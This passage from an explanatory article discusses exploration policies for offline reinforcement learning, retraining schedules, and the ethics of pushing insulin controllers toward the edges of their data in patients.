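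Waiting for flags is a slow way to collect data. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) train a policy to look for unfamiliar states. Designers choose a moderate level of uncertainty, and the reward encourages the policy to reach states at that level and discourages it from going beyond. With this reward alone, the policy can stay at the first such state it reaches, so a second term rewards movement along the boundary. The policy stays fixed while it collects data, and developers retrain it offline afterwards.

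They tested the idea on a simulated point moving across a flat map, and gave the policy a correct map of the uncertainty. They acknowledge that a real uncertainty score would need calibration for the task, with a safety margin. A more basic objection in medicine is that steering a patient to the edge of the insulin data to gather more is an experiment on that person, and belongs in a trial with consent and supervision rather than in routine treatment. A robot can visit the edge of its map with little risk, but a patient at the edge of the data may have unusually low glucose or unusually high active insulin.

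How often to retrain a controller is therefore a safety decision as well as a technical one. Boris Kovatchev, who directs the Virginia diabetes centre, told UVA Health that neural networks could make real-time personalised insulin delivery possible, with an algorithm that learns from its wearer. Moore and colleagues instead used a fixed policy for their volunteers, because its safety was easier to argue before an ethics board and they expected regulators to demand less of it too. A controller that updated itself every night would need a new threshold and new test results after each update.
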